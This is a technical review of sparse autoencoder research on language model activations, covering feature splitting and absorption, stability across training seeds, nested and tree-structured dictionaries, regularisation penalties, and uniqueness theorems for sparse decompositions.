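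If weekdays are seven clusters, a dictionary with one latent for each day would fit them well, and rotating those latents would increase the error, so seven would be a special number after all. Gupta and colleagues caution that it is not fully understood why some regions are less sensitive to changes, which limits the evidence from the step-like response. Weekdays are also discrete by nature, and they leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work. The argument from free rotation still holds for a continuous feature, but weekdays are probably a poor example of one.

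### Why such features split

Dalili and Mahdavi prove that features with several dimensions force splitting in two ways. The first is a matter of geometry. Suppose that a feature can point in any direction within $d$ dimensions, that its strength is $t$, and that at most $k$ latents can be active for it at a time, with $k$ smaller than $d$. To keep the error below $\varepsilon$ everywhere, the dictionary needs at least

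$$C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

latents, where $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$. For a circle with one active latent, the number grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, as in the calculation above. For a sphere in three dimensions it grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, so an error ten times smaller requires about a hundred times as many latents. If $d$ latents can be active together, and their values can be negative, $d$ latents are enough.

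The second way is through the L1 penalty, which makes the dictionary with $d$ latents at right angles unstable. As with the compound latent for "blue square", representing an activation with one latent that points in its direction incurs a smaller penalty than using two latents at an angle to it. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that turning a spare latent to point between the existing ones therefore lowers the average loss. They argue that this continues until every direction is within an angle of roughly $\lambda/t$ of some latent.

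Their proof assumes that each activation receives the best possible latent values, but a real SAE must compute them with a simple encoder. Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU dictionaries on points from a circle. The loss kept falling as the dictionary grew, until the circle had taken up dozens of latents. When the points' distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, the latents no longer tiled the circle and the loss levelled off early. This is probably because of the encoder. A ReLU latent needs a negative bias to fire only on a short arc, and a bias that gives the right value at one distance gives the wrong value at another.

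This makes it hard to say how much of the splitting in language models comes from such features. In a simulation by Michaud and colleagues, one very common feature of this kind took up nearly all of a dictionary's 100 million latents, and the dictionary captured only 3 million features. The experiment with varying strength gives them hope that real SAEs avoid this outcome.

Dalili and Mahdavi's remedy is to use groups of latents as the unit, rather than individual latents. Each group in their subspace-aware SAE can represent several dimensions. The encoder keeps the groups with the strongest total response, and a penalty in the loss discourages a group from using more dimensions than it needs. For a single feature that is evenly spread over its directions, they prove that the best solution uses one group that covers exactly the feature's subspace, provided that the group is large enough and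 the penalty is not too strong. This solution is unique except for the group's position in the dictionary and a rotation inside the subspace. The rotation can change the individual latents, but not the subspace the group covers.

On artificial data containing a circle, a sphere and a helix, the new design covered each shape with one such group, while five standard designs spread each shape over tens to hundreds of latents. On GPT-2, with all designs trained on the same data, mean absorption was 4.6% for the new design and 11.4% for TopK. Automatic explanations scored almost equally well for the two, and the new design's reconstruction was slightly worse. These results are encouraging, but lower absorption doesn't establish that dictionaries from different seeds agree. The uniqueness proof also covers one feature at a time, while a language model's activations contain many overlapping features.

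### What the unstable latents represent

Gerasimov and colleagues asked whether the latents that don't reappear matter. In their main experiment, 52% of latents were stable, 10% were unstable, and 38% fell in between. They set groups of latents to zero and measured the effect on the reconstruction and on GPT-2's next-token predictions. Unstable latents fire less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones), so the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the stable latents still did much more damage on both measures.

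Stable and unstable latents also tend to respond to different things. Automatic explanations mentioned substrings 39% of the time for unstable latents and 11% for stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% of explanations for unstable latents and 32% for stable ones. GPT-5 could classify latents as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy from the explanations alone. Many of the latents that change between seeds thus seem to represent punctuation, capital letters and word fragments, while more of the stable ones represent constructions and broader meanings.

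But the unstable latents are not simply noise. The main directions spanned by the unstable latents in one run accurately accounted for those in other runs, even though the individual latents did not match. A classifier trained to recognise unstable decoder directions in one dictionary worked almost as well on another. The dictionaries appear to cover the same region of the activation space but divide it differently.

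This region has many more dimensions than the plane of a circle. By the measure Gerasimov and colleagues used, the unstable latents filled about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones. The region probably contains many features, so a researcher who knows the region still does not know which concepts are in it.

To test whether a shared subspace could make latents unstable across runs, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. The latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the runs found similar subspaces for them. Rotation within the plane cannot fully explain this, because four or more evenly spaced latents in a plane would always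 have a match at a cosine of 0.7. Some of these latents may have been bunched together in the plane or mixed with directions outside it. The researchers present the experiment as evidence for a possible mechanism, not as proof that it causes every unstable latent in a language model.

Most of the stability across training runs disappeared when SAEs were trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, and this held over a wide range of thresholds. Automatic explanations could still score highly, so a latent can have a plausible label even if it reflects nothing the model has learned. Measuring whether latents reappear across runs is useful because it distinguishes the trained model from the untrained one.

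### Attempts to make runs agree

*Archetypal SAE* (2025) proposes making a dictionary more stable by restricting the directions its latents can take. Each decoder direction must be a weighted average of activations, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. In practice, the method clusters the activations and forms the directions from the cluster centres. A relaxed version lets each direction move a limited distance from these averages. In tests on vision models, the resulting dictionaries agreed more across training runs than those of ordinary SAEs.

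Brzozowski and Chung argue that this agreement comes from the starting point. Every run began with one latent on each of the same cluster centres, so the decoder directions were identical before training. Ordinary SAEs began from different random directions. To separate the effect of the restriction from that of the shared start, Brzozowski and Chung trained pairs of dictionaries with and without each. The distance in the table is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between matched latents, so lower values mean closer agreement.

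| Design | Vision model: distance | Vision model: variance explained | Pythia 160M: distance | Pythia 160M: variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 57.3% | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 54.2% | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |

An ordinary TopK dictionary with a shared start was the most stable of the three, so the restriction was not needed for the improvement and seems to have worked against it. When archetypal dictionaries began from different random directions, the distance between them fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens. Ordinary TopK dictionaries reached about 0.17. (This test used nearest neighbours, so the numbers are not directly comparable with the table.)

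Brzozowski and Chung also found that cosine similarity can make cluster centres look alike even when they represent different things. If the activations have a large mean, the centres all point roughly the same way from the origin, so the cosine between them is high. In Pythia, the average cosine between two cluster centres was 0.36, and subtracting the mean activation reduced it to almost zero. They applied this correction in their own comparisons.

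Their criticism is convincing about the source of the reported stability. The experiments are too small to rule out other benefits, since they cover only one image class and one layer of a small language model, with no search over settings. A shared starting point can still help with reproducing a result. But it is like agreeing in advance where to place the latents on the circle, so that two teams get the same answer without any evidence that it describes the model better than another answer would.

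A shared seed can also mislead researchers by accident. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every dictionary in Gemma Scope began from the same seed. They suspect this partly explains why another group succeeded in matching latents between neighbouring layers.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026) propose another remedy in *Aligned Training*. For each latent, they take the dot product of the encoder weights and the decoder direction, which measures how strongly the latent responds to its own direction. In standard SAEs, many latents have a value near 1, but a substantial group have values near 0 and tend to be harder to interpret. Aligned training fixes the value at exactly 1 for every latent. It requires no additional settings and does not constrain the decoder.

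For TopK dictionaries with about 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B, aligned runs were closer to each other than standard runs were throughout training, and the gap widened. The method also removed nearly all dead latents and generally improved reconstruction. Unlike the archetypal comparison, this one does not depend on giving only one method a shared start.

Part of the improvement may come from bringing dead or barely trained latents into use. The measure averages over the whole dictionary, so this could raise agreement even if the other latents were no more consistent than before. The constraint also does not determine the latents in the circle example. With one active latent at a time, the encoder weights can equal the decoder direction, so every rotation of the set gives a value of 1. Aligned training seems to remove some accidental differences between runs, but it cannot remove an ambiguity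 in the data. Its tests cover only two fairly small models.

Gerasimov and colleagues instead combined several runs. They pooled the latents, removed near-duplicates, and started a new dictionary from the latents most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as a standard dictionary and contained more stable latents. But the further training made some latents less stable, which suggests that directions that vary between runs can help reconstruction.

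### What agreement between runs can establish

In GPT-2, about half of the latents in a TopK dictionary reappear when the seed changes, including most of those that matter for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable latents cover the same region in each run, but their individual directions vary, and so do the rare patterns that get a latent. A researcher who finds an interesting latent can check whether it reappears in other runs before treating it as a finding about the model. If it doesn't, the subspace it belongs to may still be reproducible.

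A latent that reappears across runs is not necessarily a canonical unit, because every run has the same training objective and can therefore produce the same error. Moving the meaning "starts with S" into the latent for "short" lowers the loss whatever the seed, and so does a compound latent for "blue square" in a large enough dictionary. The 96 dictionaries in the main experiment were also all the same size, so a latent that appeared in every one could still split in a larger dictionary, and its parts could be just as reproducible.

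## Attempts to build dictionaries with several levels

Repeated training runs can show which latents are reproducible, but not which dictionary size is right. Several groups have tried to avoid choosing between a small dictionary with general latents and a large one with specific latents. If concepts form a hierarchy, one dictionary could contain latents for both "punctuation mark" and "comma", and both could fire on a comma. Ordinary training favours one active latent over two, so the new methods change the training objective.

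### Nested dictionaries

The best-known design is the Matryoshka SAE, which takes its name from Russian nesting dolls. The main version in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* has 65,536 latents in five levels. Training works as follows:

1. The encoder computes activation values for all the latents, as in an ordinary SAE.
2. The decoder rebuilds the activation from the first 2,048 latents alone.
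3. It does the same with the first 6,144 latents, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and finally all of them.
4. Training minimises the sum of the five squared errors.

For levels of size $m_1 < \dots < m_n$, the loss is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big\|\,x-\Big(b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_{j\le m_i} f_j(x)\,d_j\Big)\Big\|^2,$$

where $f_j(x)$ is the activation value of latent $j$ and $d_j$ is its decoder direction. An extra term, which many SAEs share, keeps latents from dying. BatchTopK keeps the latents sparse.

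A latent among the first 2,048 takes part in all five reconstructions, while one of the last 34,816 takes part in only one. The early latents have to reduce the error on many inputs without the later ones, and this favours common and general concepts.

The earlier numerical example of absorption shows why a general latent can no longer stay inactive on the inputs that later latents cover. In that example, a parent feature with direction $p$ occurs alone on 20% of inputs and together with its child $c$ on 5%. Suppose the first level contains only the parent latent and the second contains both.

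- If the parent latent fires on every case, the first level misses only $c$, on 5% of inputs, for an average error of 0.05.
- If the child latent has absorbed the parent's meaning, the parent latent is silent on those inputs. The first level then misses all of $p + c$, for an error of 0.10.

The second level reconstructs every input perfectly in both cases. With an L1 penalty at both levels and $\lambda = 0.1$, absorption reduces the penalty by about 0.008, ignoring shrinkage, but adds 0.05 to the error, so it no longer lowers the loss.

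This protection works only between levels. If a parent and its child are in the same level, no reconstruction includes one without the other, and the child can absorb the parent's cases as before. More than half of the latents in the Gemma dictionaries are in the last level.

### Gains and costs

Matryoshka SAEs were first tested on artificial data with 20 features arranged in a tree. Parent latents in a standard SAE switched off when their child features were present, while those in a Matryoshka SAE stayed on. The Matryoshka SAE's decoder directions also closely matched the true feature directions.

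The same contrast appeared in a small model trained on children's stories. A dictionary with 300 latents had one for female words, which fired on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", because a separate latent fired on that name instead. A Matryoshka dictionary with 25,000 latents had individual latents for Lily and Sue and still had general ones without these gaps.

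The researchers compared the five-level design with BatchTopK dictionaries of the same size on Gemma 2 2B. The table shows the results at an L0 of 40, with absorption and splitting measured on first letters.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents per letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka design thus greatly reduced absorption with a small loss of accuracy. When the researchers passed the reconstructions back into Gemma, the two designs affected its predictions about equally at higher L0 values. The Matryoshka design took about 50% longer to train. As the dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, most Matryoshka scores held steady or improved, while those of other designs often fell.

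But in a network trained on chess, where researchers know what a good dictionary should find, Matryoshka SAEs recovered the state of the board no better than other designs. They did slightly worse with 150 or more active latents, possibly because the network's activations have only 512 dimensions. Facts about which piece stands on which square may also be less hierarchical than words, which would leave less absorption to prevent.

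### Feature hedging

Making a small group of latents reconstruct activations on its own can cause feature hedging, in which a latent for one feature picks up part of another. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that this happens when a dictionary has fewer latents than there are features and the features are correlated.

In the same numerical example, the single latent in the first level had an error of 0.05 when its direction was $p$. Tilting the direction towards $c$ makes it fit the inputs with $p + c$ better and those with $p$ alone slightly worse. The error is lowest, at about 0.038, when the direction contains 0.24 of $c$ for every 1 of $p$. When Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with one latent on data with these frequencies, the latent's direction contained about a quarter as much of the child as of the parent. A stronger L1 penalty did not help, because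 the tilted latent fires on the same inputs as an untilted one.

Unlike absorption, hedging comes from the reconstruction error, not the pressure for sparsity. It requires only that features be correlated, not that they form a hierarchy. If the correlation is negative, the latent for one feature contains a negative amount of the other. Hedging gets worse in narrower dictionaries, so shrinking a dictionary to prevent absorption increases hedging.

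To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continued training it alongside an unchanged copy. If an old latent's decoder direction had included part of a feature that now has its own latent, that direction should lose that part. In Gemma 2 2B, this happened much more in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer than in larger ones, but it still happened with 65,536. In one case, they added a single latent, and it came to respond to links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most in that direction responds to "rel", an attribute that web pages use for these and other links.

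The smallest level in the Gemma Matryoshka dictionaries has 2,048 latents, well within the range where hedging was severe. A general latent at that level may fire in every case it should, even though its direction also includes some of its most common sub-cases. Absorption tests check for latents that fail to fire, so they can miss this fault.

Hedging adds some of the child's direction to a parent latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts it, so Chanin and colleagues gave each level's error its own weight in the loss. On artificial data with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner level made the two effects almost cancel out. On Gemma 2 2B, they set each level's weight to a fixed multiple of the next larger level's. A multiple of about 0.75 did better than a standard SAE or an equally weighted Matryoshka SAE on splitting and on finding single latents for known concepts,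 while absorption stayed low.

But one of their tests, which removes a misleading correlation from a classifier, gave better results at higher multiples, and they could not explain why. They also show that a single weight cannot always balance every feature. The Matryoshka researchers had also tried giving less weight to the smaller levels, which improved the model's predictions from the reconstructions but increased absorption.

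### Explicit parents and children

A Matryoshka dictionary orders its latents but does not record which specific latent belongs to which general one. Researchers usually infer these links from co-activation, treating one latent as another's parent if it is active almost every time the other fires. *Tree SAE* gives examples from GPT-2 small where this inference is wrong.

One latent fired on about 20% of tokens and had no recognisable meaning, yet by this test it was the parent of many narrower latents. Another latent responded to words about time, such as "today" and "morning". Its supposed children included a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time latent was also weakly active on those words.

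The researchers add what they call a reconstruction condition. They train a linear probe to detect the tokens on which the supposed child fires, and use the probe's direction $w$ as the direction of the child's concept. The pair's score is the lower of two cosines,

$$\min(w\cdot d_{\text{child}},\; w\cdot d_{\text{parent}}),$$

where all directions have length 1. The score is high only if both latents contribute to the child's concept.

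Suppose the child's concept has the direction $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$. Separate latents for $p$ and $c$ each have a cosine of 0.71 with it, so the pair scores 0.71. If the direction for party names is at right angles to the time latent, that pair scores 0. A pair with full absorption would also score 0.71, even though the parent does not fire when the child does, so the condition is not enough by itself. In GPT-2 small, a latent for number prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" matched the probe for "Monday" better than the time latent did. Checking co-activation as well rules out both kinds of error.

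The new design builds the links into the dictionary. A latent in a lower level can have one parent and can fire only when that parent is active. A "short" latent under the S latent can therefore never fire without it, although a latent in another branch could still absorb the letter. The loss sums the errors of successive levels, as in a Matryoshka SAE. During training, the method moves dead latents to the parents with the most accumulated error per child.

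On one layer of GPT-2 small, with 24,576 latents, Tree SAEs had about as little absorption and splitting as Matryoshka SAEs and reconstructed activations better. They also had more pairs that met both conditions. The design partly enforces this, but the advantage remained when the researchers looked for pairs by co-activation and ignored the tree. Some pairs still failed the reconstruction condition, and the dictionaries had more dead latents than other designs.

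A tree makes the strong assumption that each latent has only one parent. A latent for the word "short" could belong under words that start with S, adjectives, or words that describe size. When the Matryoshka researchers traced latents across dictionaries of different sizes, some had several possible parents, and the researchers kept only the strongest link to simplify the diagram. Frequent parents also have more children because they accumulate more error, just as frequent topics get more latents in an ordinary dictionary.

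### Penalties on shared directions

Two other methods keep a dictionary with a single level and discourage latents from sharing parts of their directions. Levinson targets composition. He trains a small meta-SAE alongside the main dictionary and penalises every latent whose decoder direction the meta-SAE can rebuild easily. If $e_i$ is the squared error for latent $i$, the penalty is the average of

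$$\exp(-e_i/\sigma^2)$$

over all latents, where $\sigma^2$ sets how quickly the penalty falls. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, a latent with an error of 0.1 contributes 0.90, and one with an error of 0.9 contributes 0.41. Training alternates between the two SAEs, so the meta-SAE keeps adapting to the new directions.

In GPT-2 large, with 20,480 latents and 1,800 meta-latents, the best setting reduced the average correlation between latents' firing by 7.5%. Automatic explanations scored 0.248 on a scale where chance is 0, compared with 0.230 for a standard dictionary. Only 51.6% of matched latents improved, and the squared reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. The strongest penalty made the correlations worse, although Levinson states that the effect grows steadily with the penalty. The setting that worked best in GPT-2 large also raised explanation scores in Gemma 2 9B, but Levinson had not fully trained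 those dictionaries and calls the results directional.

Levinson's examples show how hard it is to tell better units from narrower ones. In GPT-2 large, one latent for "too" split into one for "too hot" and one for "me too", which is an improvement because the meanings differ. In Gemma, a latent for "cookies" became one for food and two for web privacy, and the two privacy latents look like ordinary splitting. Levinson did not measure absorption, but his penalty might reduce it, since latents that have all absorbed "starts with S" share a component that the meta-SAE can find.

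Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, target splitting and absorption. They argue that both occur because ordinary sparsity objectives treat each input separately, so nothing makes the dictionary use the same latent for a concept every time. C²R, short for cross-sample consistency regularization, adds a penalty that depends on a whole batch of inputs. For each latent $i$, it finds the latent $j$ with the most similar decoder direction and computes

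$$\rho^2\left(\|z_i\|_2+\|z_j\|_2\right).$$

Here $\rho$ is the cosine between the two directions, or zero if the cosine is negative. $z_i$ is the vector of latent $i$'s activations across the batch, and its norm $\|z_i\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares.

Consider a batch of 100 inputs with the frequencies from the earlier example, 20 with the parent alone and 5 with both features.

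| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of activation values (L1) | 30 | 27.1 |
| Sum of the two norms | 7.24 | 7.63 |
| $\rho^2$ | 0 | 0.5 |
| C²R penalty | 0 | 3.8 |

L1 favours absorption, while the full penalty favours separate latents. The norms favour separate latents only over full absorption. Their sum is lowest, at 7.07, when the child latent has absorbed a third of the parent's strength, so they would not remove a small amount of absorption. The factor $\rho^2$ solves this problem here, because latents at right angles incur no penalty. Jin and colleagues base their theoretical guarantee on the norms and accept that it is conditional. In 88.1% of the 4,555 absorbing pairs they checked, absorption had gone far enough for the norms to reduce it.

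They tested the method on Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 latents. The table gives averages over five training runs at an L0 of 100. OrtSAE is an earlier design that penalises similar decoder directions regardless of activation values. The prediction score is 1 if replacing Gemma's activations with reconstructions leaves the model's output unchanged.

| Design | Absorption | Latents per letter | Average highest cosine | Prediction score |
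|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 1.10 | 0.33 | 0.9621 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 1.07 | 0.19 | 0.9597 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 1.06 | 0.10 | 0.9615 |
| C²R | 0.066 | 1.04 | 0.10 | 0.9628 |

C²R reduces absorption by about two-thirds with no loss in prediction. The Matryoshka absorption rate is roughly half of C²R's, with slightly worse prediction, although Jin and colleagues describe C²R's absorption as the best. The difference between C²R and OrtSAE is within the variation between runs. There was little splitting to remove. The low cosines are weak evidence of better units because the penalty reduces cosines directly. The researchers report that the method also works on two models with 8 billion parameters.

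Jin and colleagues acknowledge that C²R may suppress distinct features whose directions are similar. How serious this is depends on the model. If similar latents are compounds with a common part, pushing them apart can help recover the parts. But if Bricken and colleagues are right that models store related features in nearly the same direction, the penalty distorts latents that were already correct.

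### How many levels, and how large?

None of these methods finds the right level of detail by itself. The Matryoshka researchers compared dictionaries with three, five and ten levels. Three levels gave better predictions but more absorption, while ten gave slightly less absorption but much worse predictions and less interpretable latents. They chose five as a reasonable compromise. They also tried drawing the level sizes at random during training, which removes fixed boundaries but requires choosing a probability distribution, and the results were similar or slightly worse.

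The Tree SAE researchers set their level sizes to multiples of GPT-2 small's activation size and copied the sparsity of each level from Matryoshka SAEs. Levinson took the approximate ratio of meta-latents to latents from earlier work without testing others. C²R has no levels to set, but researchers still choose the dictionary size and the penalty strength.

The levels of a Matryoshka dictionary depend on how frequent concepts are as well as how general they are. Frequent concepts reduce the error most, so the first level can contain a latent for one very common word. A rare subject's general concept and all its sub-cases may end up together in the last level, where nothing protects the general concept from absorption.

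Relations between latents are easier to establish. Researchers can check whether a latent for female words stays active on "Lily" and whether its direction contributes to the model's representation of that name. But a dictionary with five levels might place "Lily" directly under female words, while one with ten might put female names in between. Either arrangement can give the lower nested loss, depending on the sizes the researcher chose, so the loss doesn't show whether the model itself uses the intermediate category.

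## When a decomposition is unique, and what the theorems assume

Researchers have to choose the number and size of the levels in a nested dictionary. A proof that a network's activations have only one sparse decomposition would make these choices unnecessary. Some uniqueness theorems take the dictionary as given and show that each activation has only one sparse code, or one way to write it as a sum of a few directions. Others show that the activations determine the dictionary itself.

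The earlier example of coloured shapes shows why the difference matters. Suppose every colour and shape has strength 1, so that a blue square always has the activation $b + s$. There is only one way to write this activation with at most two of the six latents for individual colours and shapes, and only one way to write it with a single latent from the nine compound latents, one for each colour-shape pair. Both dictionaries fit the data perfectly and give every activation a unique code.

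### Unique codes for a given dictionary

The best-known guarantee comes from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. It depends on the dictionary's coherence $\mu$, which is the largest cosine between any two of its directions, ignoring the sign. If

$$\mu < \frac{1}{2K-1},$$

then two different codes with at most $K$ active latents can never produce the same activation.

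If two different such codes produced the same activation, their difference would have at most $2K$ non-zero values, and the directions weighted by those values would sum to zero. We can scale the difference so that its largest value has magnitude 1. The other terms in the sum, at most $2K-1$ of them, would have to cancel this one along its direction, but each can contribute at most $\mu$ there. Their total is at most $(2K-1)\mu$, which is less than 1, so they cannot cancel it.

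| Active latents, $K$ | Coherence must be below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.053 |
| 50 | 0.010 |

In the earlier worked example of splitting, the latents for the sub-cases of one concept had a cosine similarity of 0.92. A dictionary containing such a pair meets the condition only for $K = 1$, so the guarantee fails where splitting occurs.

The codes may still be unique, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. In practice, though, such similar latents are easy to confuse. Using the wrong one of the pair, at the strength that fits best, leaves an error of only 16% of the activation's squared length. For comparison, the TopK dictionaries that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on GPT-2 left 11% to 14% of the variance unexplained.

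Large dictionaries fail the condition even without splitting, because some directions must overlap when there are more latents than dimensions. The Welch bound, a standard lower limit on coherence, is about 0.036 for a dictionary of 24,576 latents in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, so the condition can hold only up to $K = 14$. The GPT-2 dictionaries that Leask and colleagues compared used 35 to 44 latents per input on average.

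A weaker requirement, the spark condition, is enough for uniqueness when the data is exact. Any $2K$ directions must be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Randomly chosen directions in 768 dimensions meet this condition up to $K = 384$. But two nearly parallel directions are still linearly independent, so a tiny error in the activation can change which latents appear in the code.

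### When the data determine the dictionary

Activations alone never determine a dictionary. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, treat the problem as inferring a model in which hidden concepts occur with certain probabilities and then produce activations. In one of their examples, the activation has two possible values, $u$ and $v$, which are equally common. Two models explain this equally well:

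- Concepts $c$ and $d$ each occur half the time. $c$ always produces $u$, and $d$ always produces $v$.
- Concept $a$ occurs three-quarters of the time, and produces $u$ in two-thirds of cases and $v$ in the rest. Concept $b$ occurs one-quarter of the time and always produces $v$.

Someone who observes $v$ would infer $d$ under one model, but under the other would consider $a$ and $b$ equally likely. More data cannot distinguish the models, because both predict the same frequencies. Uniqueness therefore has to come from assumptions about how concepts are distributed and how they produce activations. Squires and Ravikumar prove that, for a broad class of models, uniqueness depends on which changes of concepts are compatible with both sets of assumptions. An SAE makes such assumptions implicitly, mainly that few concepts are present at once.

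A classical theorem by Hillar and Sommer (2015), in *When Can Dictionary Learning Uniquely Recover Sparse Data from Subsamples?*, shows what sparsity can achieve. It makes three assumptions:

- Every activation is exactly a sum of at most $k$ directions from a dictionary of $m$.
- The dictionary meets the spark condition for $k$.
- The data contain enough examples, with varied strengths, of every set of $k$ latents.

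Any other dictionary of $m$ directions that represents all the data with at most $k$ latents per activation must then be the same, up to order and scale. This holds regardless of how someone found the other dictionary.

The coloured shapes show why the strengths have to vary. If they are always 1, we can add any vector $t$ to all three colour directions and subtract it from all three shape directions. Since $(b + t) + (s - t) = b + s$, the new dictionary is just as accurate and just as sparse. If $t$ is the direction for "circle", the circle latent becomes zero and we can drop it, leaving five latents with circle as the default shape. If colour and shape vary in strength independently, the added and subtracted $t$ no longer always cancel.

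Language data cannot cover every combination either. A dictionary of 16,384 latents has about 730 billion sets of three, and the latents in many of those sets would never occur together in text. The theorem also compares only dictionaries with the same $m$ and $k$, so we cannot use it to judge whether a dictionary with 512 latents is better than one with 16,384.

### Uniqueness up to splitting

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, drop the assumption that the number of features is known. They prove that, under certain conditions, the decomposition is unique up to order, scale and splitting. Under these conditions there is a smallest set of features, and the features in any alternative set fall into separate groups. A positive weighted sum of each group gives approximately one direction from the smallest set.

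If this result applied to language models, it would support treating the least-split dictionary as canonical. The conditions, however, are demanding:

- Each activation contains only a small, fixed number of features.
- A feature is reasonably strong on average when it is present.
- Any two features have nearly perpendicular directions.
- Features seldom occur together. For any two of them, the share of one's occurrences that also contain the other must be far below $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of features.

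For 16,384 features, $1/\sqrt{n}$ is about 0.8%. In a hierarchy, the share is 100%, because every labrador is a dog and the word "short" always starts with S. The theorem therefore does not cover the cases that produce absorption.

It also excludes most of the splitting seen in SAEs. The alternative dictionaries must meet the same conditions as the original, and latents with a cosine similarity of 0.92 are far from perpendicular. The theorem therefore does not compare the original with a dictionary that has several such latents for "the" in different subjects.

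Chen and colleagues tested the limit on co-occurrence using artificial data with 256 features in 48 dimensions and three features active at a time. Their training method recovered the features when co-occurrence was low, but the recovery rate fell sharply as co-occurrence approached $1/\sqrt{256}$, or about 6%. They also proved that a simplified version of the method recovers all the features when the feature directions are random and further conditions hold.

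### Whether the network stores its variables linearly

All these theorems assume that activations are sums of feature directions. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) examines when training would produce such activations. It considers a classifier whose inputs depend on hidden variables, and assumes that the correct label probabilities depend on weighted sums of those variables, $n'$ of which are independent.

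If the classifier's internal representation has at least $n'$ dimensions, they prove that every optimal solution is linear in the variables, apart from parts that don't affect the output. With fewer dimensions, the optimum is generally nonlinear. They confirmed this on artificial data with $n' = 8$. Nonlinear encoders beat linear ones when the representation had two, four or six dimensions, and both were nearly perfect with eight or ten.

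The number of variables can be larger than $n'$. Suppose 20 variables affect the labels only through eight weighted sums, and at most three variables are active at once. If the sums meet the spark condition, an eight-dimensional representation contains enough information to recover all 20 variables. This is a good explanation of how superposition and a linear representation can coexist.

It is less clear whether language models are in this favourable regime. GPT-2 small uses a vector of 768 numbers to predict which of about 50,000 tokens comes next. If the correct predictions depend on more than 768 independent sums, the best representation would generally be nonlinear.

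Zhou and Klindt also assume that the data have one true list of variables. The recovery theorem shows that the representation preserves the variables on that list, but it doesn't determine whether the list should contain "dog", "labrador" or both.

### Representational atoms

Hu and colleagues make the strongest recent case for canonical units. They define representational atoms as a set of nearly perpendicular directions such that every activation is a sum of at most $K$ of them. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) gives an earlier form of this definition.

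Hu and colleagues rescale the space using statistics of the activations before measuring angles, because ordinary cosines depend partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. If we multiply the activations by an invertible matrix and undo the change in the next layer, the network's output stays the same but the cosines between directions change. In three language models, the angles between mostly unrelated things centred on 90° after rescaling, as we would expect, while ordinary angles were shifted away from it.

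They judge candidate atoms by two scores. Fidelity is the share of variance that the reconstruction explains. Stability is based on the coherence condition. A dictionary would fail this condition if even one pair of latents were too similar or one input activated too many latents, so they use quantiles instead. $K_q$ is the number of active latents that a share $q$ of inputs do not exceed, and $\mu_q$ is the cosine that a share $q$ of latent pairs do not exceed. Stability is the largest $q$ for which

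$$\mu_q < \frac{1}{2K_q-1}.$$

Their main theorem concerns SAEs in which a latent fires only when its response passes a threshold. Suppose that three atoms are active, each with strength 1, and that the overlap between any two atoms is at most 0.1. A latent's response is then at most 0.3 if its atom is inactive and at least 0.8 if its atom is active. With any threshold between these values, only the latents for the active atoms fire, and all of them do. When all strengths are equal, this works whenever the overlap is below $1/(2K-1)$, the same limit as before.

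Hu and colleagues tested this with a design called BiJumpReLU, in which each latent has a positive and a negative threshold, so one latent can represent a direction and its opposite. They compared it with four other designs in eight combinations of model and data, covering language models and image generators. BiJumpReLU had the highest average stability and fidelity in all eight. Its stability ranged from 98.3 to 99.8 out of 100, and its fidelity from 85.5 to 97.3. The next-best design, JumpReLU, had stability between 64.1 and 98.4.

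Despite these scores, the results do not show that the atoms are unique. The proof sets the SAE's decoder to the true atoms, so it shows that a suitable SAE exists, but not that training will find it or that no other dictionary would do equally well. The proof also establishes only which latents fire. An active latent's value includes interference from other atoms as well as the strength of its own, so the exact reconstruction that the theorem claims does not follow in general.

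"Stability" here means that the latents within one dictionary are distinguishable, whereas the earlier seed experiments tested whether latents reappear in other training runs. Hu and colleagues do not report testing whether dictionaries with different seeds or sizes contain the same atoms. Their margins of error for the scores describe variation across layers or stages of image generation.

The score can also miss splitting. The dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B had about 221,000 latents. A stability of 99.78 allows up to 0.22% of pairs to be more similar than the limit, or almost 490 close neighbours per latent on average. Every latent could therefore belong to a large cluster of near-duplicates, and the score could still be 99.78.

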